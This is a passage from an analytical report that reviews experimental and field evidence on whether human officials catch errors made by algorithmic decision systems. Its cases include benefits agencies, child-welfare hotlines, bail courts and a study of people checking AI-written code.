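The researchers recruited 2,140 people online in the United States. Half dealt with criminal defendants, whom a court could release or detain before trial, and half with applicants for government home improvement loans. Only some participants saw a predictor's score. Within each group, three-quarters made 30 yes-or-no decisions, while the rest estimated the risk for 40 people. They kept these tasks separate because asking participants to estimate a risk would itself make them think about risk.

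They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the decision-makers perceived, and fitted a formula to the decisions:

log-odds of a refusal = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × risk × shown

Here "shown" is 1 if the participant saw the score and 0 if not. If the score changes only people's estimates of risk, c and d should both be zero. For example, suppose a is −3 and b is 0.06 per percentage point of risk. Participants would then refuse an applicant with a perceived risk of 30% about 23% of the time. If c were 0.4, those shown the score would refuse that applicant 31% of the time at the same perceived risk.

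With loans, people who saw the score were more cautious at every level of perceived risk. With defendants, they responded more strongly to increases in perceived risk. Green and Chen then simulated outcomes for more than 4,000 defendants and loan applicants, and compared the results with what would have happened if the score had improved people's predictions and changed nothing else. In the simulations, this change in how people weighed risk reduced government lending by 8.3% and increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9%.

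The score did make people's predictions more accurate, so an agency that tested only accuracy would have called it a success. The result is also worrying for people with unusual claims, although the experiment didn't look at them separately. Their claims often depend on a fact that the score doesn't include, and a reviewer who gives more weight to risk has to give less to other factors.

### How far people follow the output

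In 2023, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three survey experiments they had run in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

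Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report finding no automation bias, which is true if the term means deferring to a machine more than to a person. But their comparison can't rule out that officials ignore good evidence because of a wrong prediction, which is the same mistake whether the prediction came from a machine or a person.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen had earlier found racial bias in how people respond to risk scores.

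The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a risk algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, the finding is encouraging but may not last. The result could also reflect a lasting difference between officials and the public, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

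The largest experiment with professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

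A third of the professionals had no help. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both traits. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had.

Even when the AI most strongly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and rated the two as equally fair.

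| Average result | No AI | With generic AI | Generic AI's own picks | With fair AI | Fair AI's own picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without an AI, the professionals chose about as well as chance, and access to one didn't improve their choices. The AI's advantage over them may be somewhat inflated, since the researchers trained and tested the models on the same applicants. Still, the professionals frequently overrode the system, and their decisions were no better for it.

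The Centre has described this result in several ways. EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the study, wrote in a summary that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", and the conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* called this algorithm aversion. By contrast, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that people were equally likely to follow either AI, which could give the impression that they followed both quite often. The 55% figure is compatible with all of these descriptions.

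People can adopt an AI's bias even when they reject most of its advice. The generic AI influenced the professionals only weakly, but they still chose Italian applicants less often when they used it. Men slightly favoured women when choosing alone but favoured men when using the generic AI.

Participants deferred much more in other experiments. In a simulated hiring task, Kuhl and Bush (2025) gave people recommendations that favoured one gender. Participants followed about 70% of the recommendations when the candidates had similar qualifications, and only 8 of 294 noticed the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated systems that preferred candidates of a particular race. Participants favoured those candidates up to 90% of the time.

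Results ranged from 55% to 90%, so no single rate of deference can be applied to a benefits office. These tasks also differ from checking a claim. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw the same six facts as the generic AI, so they had no other information that could reveal its errors, whereas a caseworker can compare the AI's output with the claimant's letter in the file.

### When most of the queue has the same answer

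If the system decides ordinary claims and refers the rest to reviewers, it also determines the mix of claims they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested whether that mix affects people's accuracy.

They first examined which cases three deferral methods refer, including one that simply refers low-confidence cases. In a set of chest X-rays, only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods referred 10% of all images, they referred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. An agency would want this, because reviewers receive a larger share of the cases that were rare in the training data. But if the condition was equally rare in the test images, it would account for only about 12% to 16% of the reviewer's queue.

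The researchers then removed most examples of one category from the training data of other datasets but left the test data unchanged. For posts that might be hate speech, that category's share of the queue rose from about half to about 90% under all three methods. Similarly, if an agency trained its system when few self-employed people qualified for a benefit, and a change in the law then made most of them eligible, its queue could fill with claims that officials should approve.

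To find out how people handle such a queue, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 volunteers to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". The images were a selection of those a deferral method had referred. The share of smooth images was 90% for one group, 10% for another and 50% for a third. Nobody received feedback or knew which mix to expect.

People classified each type of galaxy more accurately when it was rare, the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people tend to miss the rare category. Those who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group and 79% among those who saw few smooth galaxies. People were also more accurate on non-smooth galaxies when those were rare. Accuracy didn't fall as the task went on, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

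Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants reacted like a student who has answered "B" five times in a row and starts to doubt the sixth "B", even if it is right. The published averages fit this idea. In the group shown 90% smooth galaxies, participants called only about 57% of them smooth, as though they expected a more even mix. After a long run of identical answers, they were also more likely to be wrong when they switched. But this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers don't regard it as conclusive.

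Suppose officials at a benefits office expect about half of 1,000 referred claimants to be eligible, when in fact 900 are. If this mistake lowered their accuracy on eligible claims from 72% to 62%, they would wrongly refuse 90 more people. The real effect may be much smaller, because officials have better ways to judge a claim than volunteers have to judge a blurry galaxy.

The study doesn't refute the prevalence effect either. Wolfe's participants searched for a hidden object, whereas these volunteers chose between two labels for something in plain view. An official looking for one wrong date in a long file has a task closer to Wolfe's. Pesenti and colleagues also removed images with unusual angles or atypical features, so the individual cases were fairly normal even though the mix was unusual.

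### Checks that miss the mistake

A reviewer may work hard and still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people with at least basic programming skills supervise an AI agent that wrote short pieces of code. Each person completed six tasks. The code was correct in two, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The instructions warned that code that passed the check could still be wrong.

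Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. Nearly everyone tried to check the code, and the table shows the main steps between trying to check it and fixing a defect. Participants fixed two more defects in other ways.

| Stage | Hidden defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the task | 40 |
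| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Error detection fell most when people checked without a particular risk in mind. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund exposed it at once, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, an official who rechecks the arithmetic on a claim could miss that the claimant resigned to look after a parent.

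The participants didn't know they had missed anything. In 34 of 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it. An agency therefore learns little about the quality of its reviews by asking its reviewers.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Seeing one correct result may have been enough to make participants less careful.

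The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It may also be too low, because participants fixed about 39% of hidden defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure makes people alert and the alertness then wears off, the group with a gap should have returned to about 39%, but it fixed only 9%. Some of that shortfall is probably chance. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

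Reviewers who corrected 39% of the errors in the earlier example of a million claims, the overall success rate in this study, would reduce the total number of errors only if they introduced errors into fewer than about 1% of the correct decisions. They would probably correct fewer than 39%, because four of the six tasks in the study began with faulty code, whereas only one in 40 decisions in the example is wrong.

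### Whether people and systems do better together

Experiments vary so much that it helps to combine them. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together.

On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But the combination did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Decision-making tasks showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, looked more promising.

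Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, adding people lowered performance to 0.54 standard deviations below the AI's own.

That resembles the earlier invented example, in which reviewers nearly halved the errors on unusual claims and added errors to ordinary ones. It suggests sending people the claims they judge better than the system does. But Vaccaro and colleagues compared whole experiments, so their data don't show that the same official will trust the system on an ordinary claim and overrule it on an unusual one. Many of the AI systems were also far weaker than current ones, which affects how often a person would judge better.

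### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The European Data Protection Supervisor suggested that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this method and two others, delaying the advice and showing it only on request. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these methods than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. But they disliked the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

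An agency can go further and never show reviewers the AI's output. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) studied people who classified wildlife photographs that an AI had referred to them. Participants were most accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. This supports Canada's practice of withholding the system's analysis of visa applications from officers. It also supports telling officers why the system referred a file, provided the reason doesn't hint at an answer.

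Hiding the system's output until reviewers have judged the claim themselves removes only one source of error. The volunteers who sorted galaxies saw no prediction and still made many mistakes. Judging first also takes as long as deciding the claim from scratch, so an agency that requires it for every file loses most of the time that automation saves.

In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000, *Accountability and Automation Bias*) found that participants who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

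Agencies often apply this idea only to overrides. Like the ICO, Gaudeul and colleagues want reviewers to have a way to justify their overrides. But if only overrides need a reason, agreeing with the system is quicker. An agency could ask for a sentence of explanation on every refusal, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the system. This follows from the logic of the accountability experiment, but the experiment didn't test it, and reviewers with a heavy caseload might paste in the same sentence each time.

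In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but it helped to give people occasional short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. A benefits office might do this by giving reviewers ten invented files every morning, several with planted errors, and showing them the answers afterwards.

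The programming study also offers some support for feedback. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second half, but when they did check, they recognised the defect more often. Every participant received the feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

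Planted errors have to resemble the real ones. A reviewer who sees a claim with a birth date in 2031 learns to look for absurd dates. The visible failures in the programming study did little to improve detection overall. If the effect of a failure does fade after one correct task, an agency would also have to plant errors very often. But according to Pesenti's results, a queue with many planted errors gives reviewers a false idea of how many real ones to expect. The researchers suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, but haven't tested whether this helps.

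The evidence on whether smaller caseloads help reviewers catch errors is indirect. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator in which an automatic system watched for malfunctions. When people also had to steer and manage fuel, they became poor at noticing the system's failures if its reliability never changed. They noticed failures very well when watching the system was their only task. A reviewer who also answers phones and has a daily target is more like the people who had several tasks.

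In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Spending longer probably helped them find defects, but part of the difference may be the time they spent fixing them. A convincing test would randomly assign officials to review 20, 40 or 80 files a day with the same planted errors. None of the experiments described here did that.

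### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most participants were not experts. Green and Chen used members of the public, and defend this by citing research in which judges and financial professionals showed many of the same biases. Expertise did matter among the programmers, with beginners fixing 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixing 57%. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had relevant jobs but an unfamiliar task. Bankers know little about how much of a gift-like loan a stranger will return in a game, so their poor results are weak evidence of how they would assess an ordinary mortgage.

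The participants also couldn't ask anyone a question, so they lacked the official's main advantage on unusual claims. The experiments therefore probably underestimate what a reviewer with time to investigate can do, though they may be quite accurate for a reviewer who has three minutes and can't contact anyone.

Finally, little depended on the answers. Green and Chen paid participants $3, plus up to $1 for accurate predictions, for about 19 minutes of work. One of the programmers said the tasks "felt low stakes" and so didn't seem to deserve much effort. An official whose decision could leave someone without an income has more reason to be careful. But the official may also have a manager who counts finished files, and after several months of seeing the system nearly always be right, may be less careful than a volunteer who expects a trick.

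## Do reviewers catch errors in working agencies and courts?

The best evidence that officials can correct a system's mistakes in their ordinary work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault accidentally showed them incorrect risk scores for real reports of child neglect. Doing this deliberately to see whether they noticed would be unethical. Evidence from Michigan's unemployment agency, Polish job centres and American bail courts is less encouraging.

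### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports suspected neglect in Allegheny County, a call worker recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model trained to estimate from public records how likely each child was to be reported again or placed in foster care. The worker saw one score from 1 to 20, based on the highest result for any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the report, and the county investigated unless a supervisor approved a decision not to.

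The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool's inputs. Some returned zero when the true figure was higher, so a family with a long record could appear to have none. Most of the wrong scores were therefore too low. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that the call workers didn't know about it.

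De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have produced. Workers did not simply follow the displayed score. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

They also seem to have picked the right families to investigate. After an investigation began, a social worker visited the home and decided whether to open a case. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. A decision to open a case doesn't prove neglect, but it is better evidence than a score because the social worker has visited the home.

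The evidence on scores that were too high is much weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those with a mistaken flag, which suggests that they noticed some of the mistakes. However, a later analysis under the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), counted only 41 reports with a mistaken flag. This gives the 57% a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The later analysis even found hints that mistaken flags led workers to investigate families unnecessarily.

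So the call workers were good at noticing danger the tool had missed, but may not have been good at rejecting its false alarms. This matters for benefits, where a fraud flag on an honest claimant is a false alarm.

The fault wasn't random either, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a report's details whether its score would be wrong. The affected families may therefore have differed from others in ways that workers could see. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. Workers were therefore doing more than making up for the low score, probably because they saw signs of danger that even the correct score would have understated.

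The workers seem to have paid attention to the tool, so its errors could have misled them. After it arrived, the share of reports investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those whose correct score called for a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

### What the call workers could see

The call workers had two sources that the fault didn't affect. They had spoken to the person making the report, and they could look up the family's history in the county's databases, where it was still correct. They also had time to look. Cheng and Chouldechova put the average time per report at 25 to 35 minutes, including the write-up for the supervisor.

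The tool displayed a score without its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs could have either helped or hindered workers in catching the fault. A screen that listed "previous referrals: 0" might have exposed it, or workers might have trusted the list and not opened the database.

They also wondered whether the result depended on people who had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this and found no evidence that experienced workers compensated for wrong scores better than newer ones. Only 11 of the 76 workers counted as senior, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the finding is mildly reassuring for an agency whose most experienced staff are about to retire.

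Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, watched the county's staff at work and asked why they disagreed with the tool. Workers made their own recommendation before they ran the score, the order the European Data Protection Supervisor suggests. In one report, a judge had told the agency to look into a family with a long history of public services, and the tool gave the family a score of 20. But the child was already in custody, so the worker saw no use in an investigation. In another, the tool gave a low score to a family in which a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The worker wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and had been reported before.

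Both are unusual cases in the sense that matters here. One fact decided the matter, and the score gave it little or no weight.

The workers' corrections helped individual families but didn't end the fault, which lasted about two and a half years. A worker who saw a strangely low score could make the right recommendation and move on to the next call. To find the cause, somebody would have had to compare many such scores with the databases.

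### Whether the workers or the tool were more accurate

Cheng and colleagues first calculated that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for the child welfare workers using it. Within a few months, the county supplied a corrected dataset and better rules for excluding reports. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with these changes, the tool alone was right 48.4% of the time and the workers 50.4%. The researchers no longer think the data show which was more accurate.

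Their finding about race held up better. In the corrected data, following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, which cut the gap from 17.9 percentage points to 7.1.

The way the accuracy figures define a correct decision is a deeper problem than the messy data. An investigation counts as correct only if the child entered foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. If an investigation leads to help and the family recovers, neither happens, and the decision counts as a mistake. Workers told the researchers that they wanted to know whether the child was safe at the time, and weren't trying to predict these outcomes.

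Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, used a better measure, hospital records. They ran a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in another American county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could consult a score similar to Allegheny's for a randomly chosen set of families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

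The teams investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk, but not more of those with high scores, so they didn't get this result by obeying the score. The gains were concentrated in complex reports, including ones where the team had expressed uncertainty. Meeting notes suggest that the score saved the teams from searching through a family's history, so they could focus on recent changes. This is the most hopeful result for unusual cases from any working agency, though complex reports aren't necessarily rare.

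The trial measured how much the tool helped officials by comparing those who had it with those who didn't. The argument over review is about whether officials improve on the tool's decisions. Testing that directly would have required letting the tool alone decide for some families, which was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills instead used a simulation, and estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. Their estimate is plausible, but it depends on assumptions that the randomised comparison doesn't require.

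### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. MiDAS treated any discrepancy, however minor, in a claimant's data as possible fraud and gave the person ten days to respond. Like Robodebt, it averaged income instead of checking individual payslips. The agency demanded roughly five times what it had paid in benefits, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

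The state reviewed about 22,000 of these cases and found that 93% did not involve fraud. Robert Charette reported a fuller count in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018. It covered findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and separated those that software made alone from those that an employee handled in some way.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings of fraud | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
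|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| With some employee involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

Nobody assigned the cases at random, so the comparison doesn't show that employees halved the error rate. An employee might have become involved because a claimant had answered the agency's questions, for example, and people who answer may differ from people who never saw the letter. "Some employee involvement" could also mean anything from a proper enquiry to a single click.

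The figures count only findings of fraud, so they leave out accusations that employees dropped. The share of false accusations that employees caught could therefore vary widely. Suppose 85% of the accusations they started with were false, as with the software's. To end up with 44% without letting any real fraud go, they would have had to throw out 86% of the false accusations. But if only 44% were false to begin with, they might not have thrown out any.

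Even on the generous reading, review was far from adequate, since employees had some part in almost 10,000 false accusations of fraud. When a system is wrong most of the time, reviewers can catch the large majority of its errors and still miss far too many.

### Poland's profiles

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. An adviser interviewed the person, a computer scored the answers, and the adviser could change the resulting profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that advisers changed fewer than one profile in 100. Poland later scrapped the system.

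I would not conclude much from this low override rate alone. Part of it was probably rubber-stamping, since some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. It could also mean that most profiles were right, although nobody seems to have checked. Or advisers might have adjusted a person's answers until the computer gave the profile they wanted, which wouldn't count as an override. The Australian care assessors can also change their tool's inputs.

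### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

Researchers have measured overrides more carefully in bail courts than in any benefits office, because many American courts give judges an algorithm's estimate of whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Bail courts aren't administrative agencies, though. A judge hears from the defendant's lawyer and has a legal independence that benefits clerks lack.

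Researchers can't easily measure whether a judge was right to overrule the algorithm, because they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang addressed this by studying a court that assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges there saw similar defendants, so the researchers could use the outcomes of people whom lenient judges released to help estimate what would have happened to those whom strict judges jailed.

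About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, describes what seemed to separate the better judges from the worse. The better judges were less likely to release people whose files contained aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. This explanation is tentative because there were only 62 judges, and the successful tenth was about six people.

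It is still a warning for anyone who relies on officials to handle unusual cases. An out-of-state address makes a file stand out, but most oddities are irrelevant, so a reviewer who departs from the system whenever something looks odd will overturn many correct decisions.

Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the first randomised trial in a real court. The judge received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used scoring tool, in a randomly selected portion of 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judge followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but that the rates of both kinds of error did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool. If the cases were split evenly, a trial of this size has a margin of error of about four percentage points for an outcome that occurs 30% of the time, so it could have missed a small effect. Grimon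 and Mills also point out that the 2023 analysis evaluated only one judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the tool's recommendations alone would have been wrong more often in this trial than a judge deciding without them, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail unnecessarily. A judge who overruled it 30% of the time may have been wise to do so, whereas most of the judges in the other study would have done better not to overrule their algorithm.

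### Why an override rate proves nothing

Suppose three offices each review 1,000 decisions, 100 of which the system got wrong, and each office overrides 100 decisions. All three report an override rate of 10%.

| | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 40 |
| Office B | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 100 |
| Office C | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 180 |

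Reviewers in Office A remove most of the errors, those in Office B leave the total unchanged, and those in Office C, who override at random, nearly double it. The effect of review depends on how the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct compares with the share of right outputs they make wrong.

For yes-or-no decisions, review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The share needed to make overrides worthwhile changes if some mistakes are worse than others. If a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant, as assumed earlier, changing refusals to grants is worthwhile when more than one in 11 of those overrides is right.

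A reviewer can correct many of a system's errors by ignoring it, so correcting many errors isn't enough by itself. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where child-welfare teams discussed 207 reports. Randomly chosen teams could look at a risk score after their initial discussion. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score.

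Teams took a score as confirmation when it agreed with them and found mid-range scores useless. When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away, often by saying that the tool relied too heavily on a family's past. Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool didn't use the current allegation, but the teams rarely treated a surprising score as a reason to look at the case again. They knew researchers were recording them, which may have affected their behavior.

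Such a team would reject nearly every score that conflicted with its own view, whether the score was right or wrong. Suppose an official ignores the system's output and decides 90% of claims correctly, whether or not the system got them right. The official corrects 90% of the system's errors, but if the system is wrong on only 25 claims in 1,000, the official leaves about 100 wrong, four times as many as the system did.

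### How an agency could measure its own reviewers

To learn how many errors its reviewers miss, an agency has to check the outputs they accepted as well as the ones they overrode, because the missed errors are among the accepted outputs.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and reviewers override 300. A specialist then makes a fresh decision on all 300 from the full file, along with a random 500 of the 9,700 that reviewers accepted. The specialist makes any necessary enquiries but doesn't see what the system or the reviewer decided.

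| | Specialist's result | Estimate for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that corrected an error | 180 of 300 | 180 |
| Overrides that spoiled a right decision | 120 of 300 | 120 |
| Accepted outputs that were wrong | 20 of 500 | 388 |

The system made about 568 errors, and reviewers corrected 180 of them, or 32%. They also changed 120 of roughly 9,432 correct decisions to wrong ones, or 1.3%. Review therefore reduced errors from about 568 to 508. An agency that looked only at overrides would have learned that 60% of them were right, but might not have noticed that two-thirds of the system's errors had gone uncorrected.

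With 20 errors in a sample of 500, reviewers could plausibly correct from about 24% to 45% of errors. A random sample would also contain very few unusual claims, so the agency would need to deliberately add more, such as those with rare diagnoses or a handwritten explanation attached.

This audit shows whether reviewers improve on the system's decisions, but it doesn't test whether seeing the system's output helps them decide better. To test that, the agency could run the system on a random group of claims and record its output without showing it to the officials deciding them. A specialist could then check decisions made by the system alone, by officials alone and by both together. This check is easier for benefits agencies than for bail courts, because agencies can often establish whether a refused claimant was entitled to the money.

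### What separates the places where review worked

Only a handful of workplaces have evidence of this kind, and they differ in almost every respect, so any comparison is suggestive at best.

Having information the system lacks seems nearly essential for catching its errors. Allegheny's workers had the phone call and the correct records. But bail judges also have information their algorithm doesn't, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied used it badly. The extra information helps only if it is relevant and the reviewer knows that it is.

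The effect of review time is harder to judge. Allegheny's workers had about half an hour, while teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, and the teams in Grimon and Mills' trial also decided within minutes. But five people discussing a report for 12 minutes use an hour of staff time, and one can look up a record while another takes notes, so a lone reviewer with 12 minutes has less chance to catch a mistake.

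Reviewers need authority to override a system's errors, but authority alone doesn't make good overrides likely. Polish advisers whose managers prohibited changes could correct almost nothing. Judges have the most freedom of the officials discussed here, and they made both the best overrides and some of the worst.

Reviewers also catch errors more easily when the information in front of them reveals the problem. In Allegheny, a low score looked wrong as soon as a worker opened the family's history. Michigan's averaged incomes would have been harder to spot, because an average looks like an ordinary figure until someone compares it with the payslips. States Newsroom quotes law professor Michele Gilman as saying that no one could explain the system's findings even when a claimant reached a judge on appeal.

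HMRC's suspension of Child Benefit fits this pattern. After the agency dropped its payroll check, a person still made each decision, but had little evidence except the travel data that had caused the mistake.

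## Do language models decide unusual cases better than officials?

Staff at Michigan's unemployment agency and at HMRC took part in thousands of wrong decisions, so putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee accuracy. An agency might do better to rely on the system, even for unusual cases. This argument is stronger for language models, because they can read a claimant's letter and consider facts that no form has a box for.

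Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that government already runs on algorithms, both in officials' heads and in official procedures. People forget things, get tired and hold racial prejudices, and groups add faults such as groupthink. The question for an agency is therefore whether human or digital algorithms work better. Their shorter essay, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), adds that officials needn't guarantee that software will be perfect.

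They want agencies to decide case by case whether to automate, and to check that the software would demonstrably improve on current practice. This is closer to Green's position than it first appears, since Green also wants evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm.

Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, separates two sources of human error. Bias pushes judgements in one direction, while noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. For numerical decisions the two add up neatly:

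average squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Sunstein argues that algorithms eliminate noise and can reduce bias, although they can also perpetuate discrimination. Suppose four officials and a program each decide how many hours of home care two people should get.

| | Hours needed | Officials award | Officials' average squared error | Program awards | Program's squared error |
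|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claimant | 20 | 14, 18, 22, 26 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Unusual claimant | 30 | 24, 28, 32, 36 | 20 | 16 | 196 |

The program does slightly better than the officials for the ordinary claimant, even though it always awards four hours too few, because the officials disagree so much. It does far worse for the unusual claimant because it doesn't account for their extra needs. Since the program is consistent, that claimant would get the same wrong answer by applying again, whereas a different official might award more.

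*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) notes that people often prefer a human decision-maker even though algorithms are generally better at forecasting and at pursuing a specified goal. But in an unusual claim, it can be unclear what the goal requires, as with the remote worker whose employer ordered all staff back to the office.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) sees great promise for AI in high-volume decisions with fairly definite criteria, such as benefit claims. AI could process applications, flag edge cases and write an individual explanation for each applicant, while maintaining or improving accuracy. Caputo wants audited AI assistance and doesn't argue that AI should overrule officials. The proposal depends on flagging edge cases, which current detectors do unevenly.

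### How often officials are wrong

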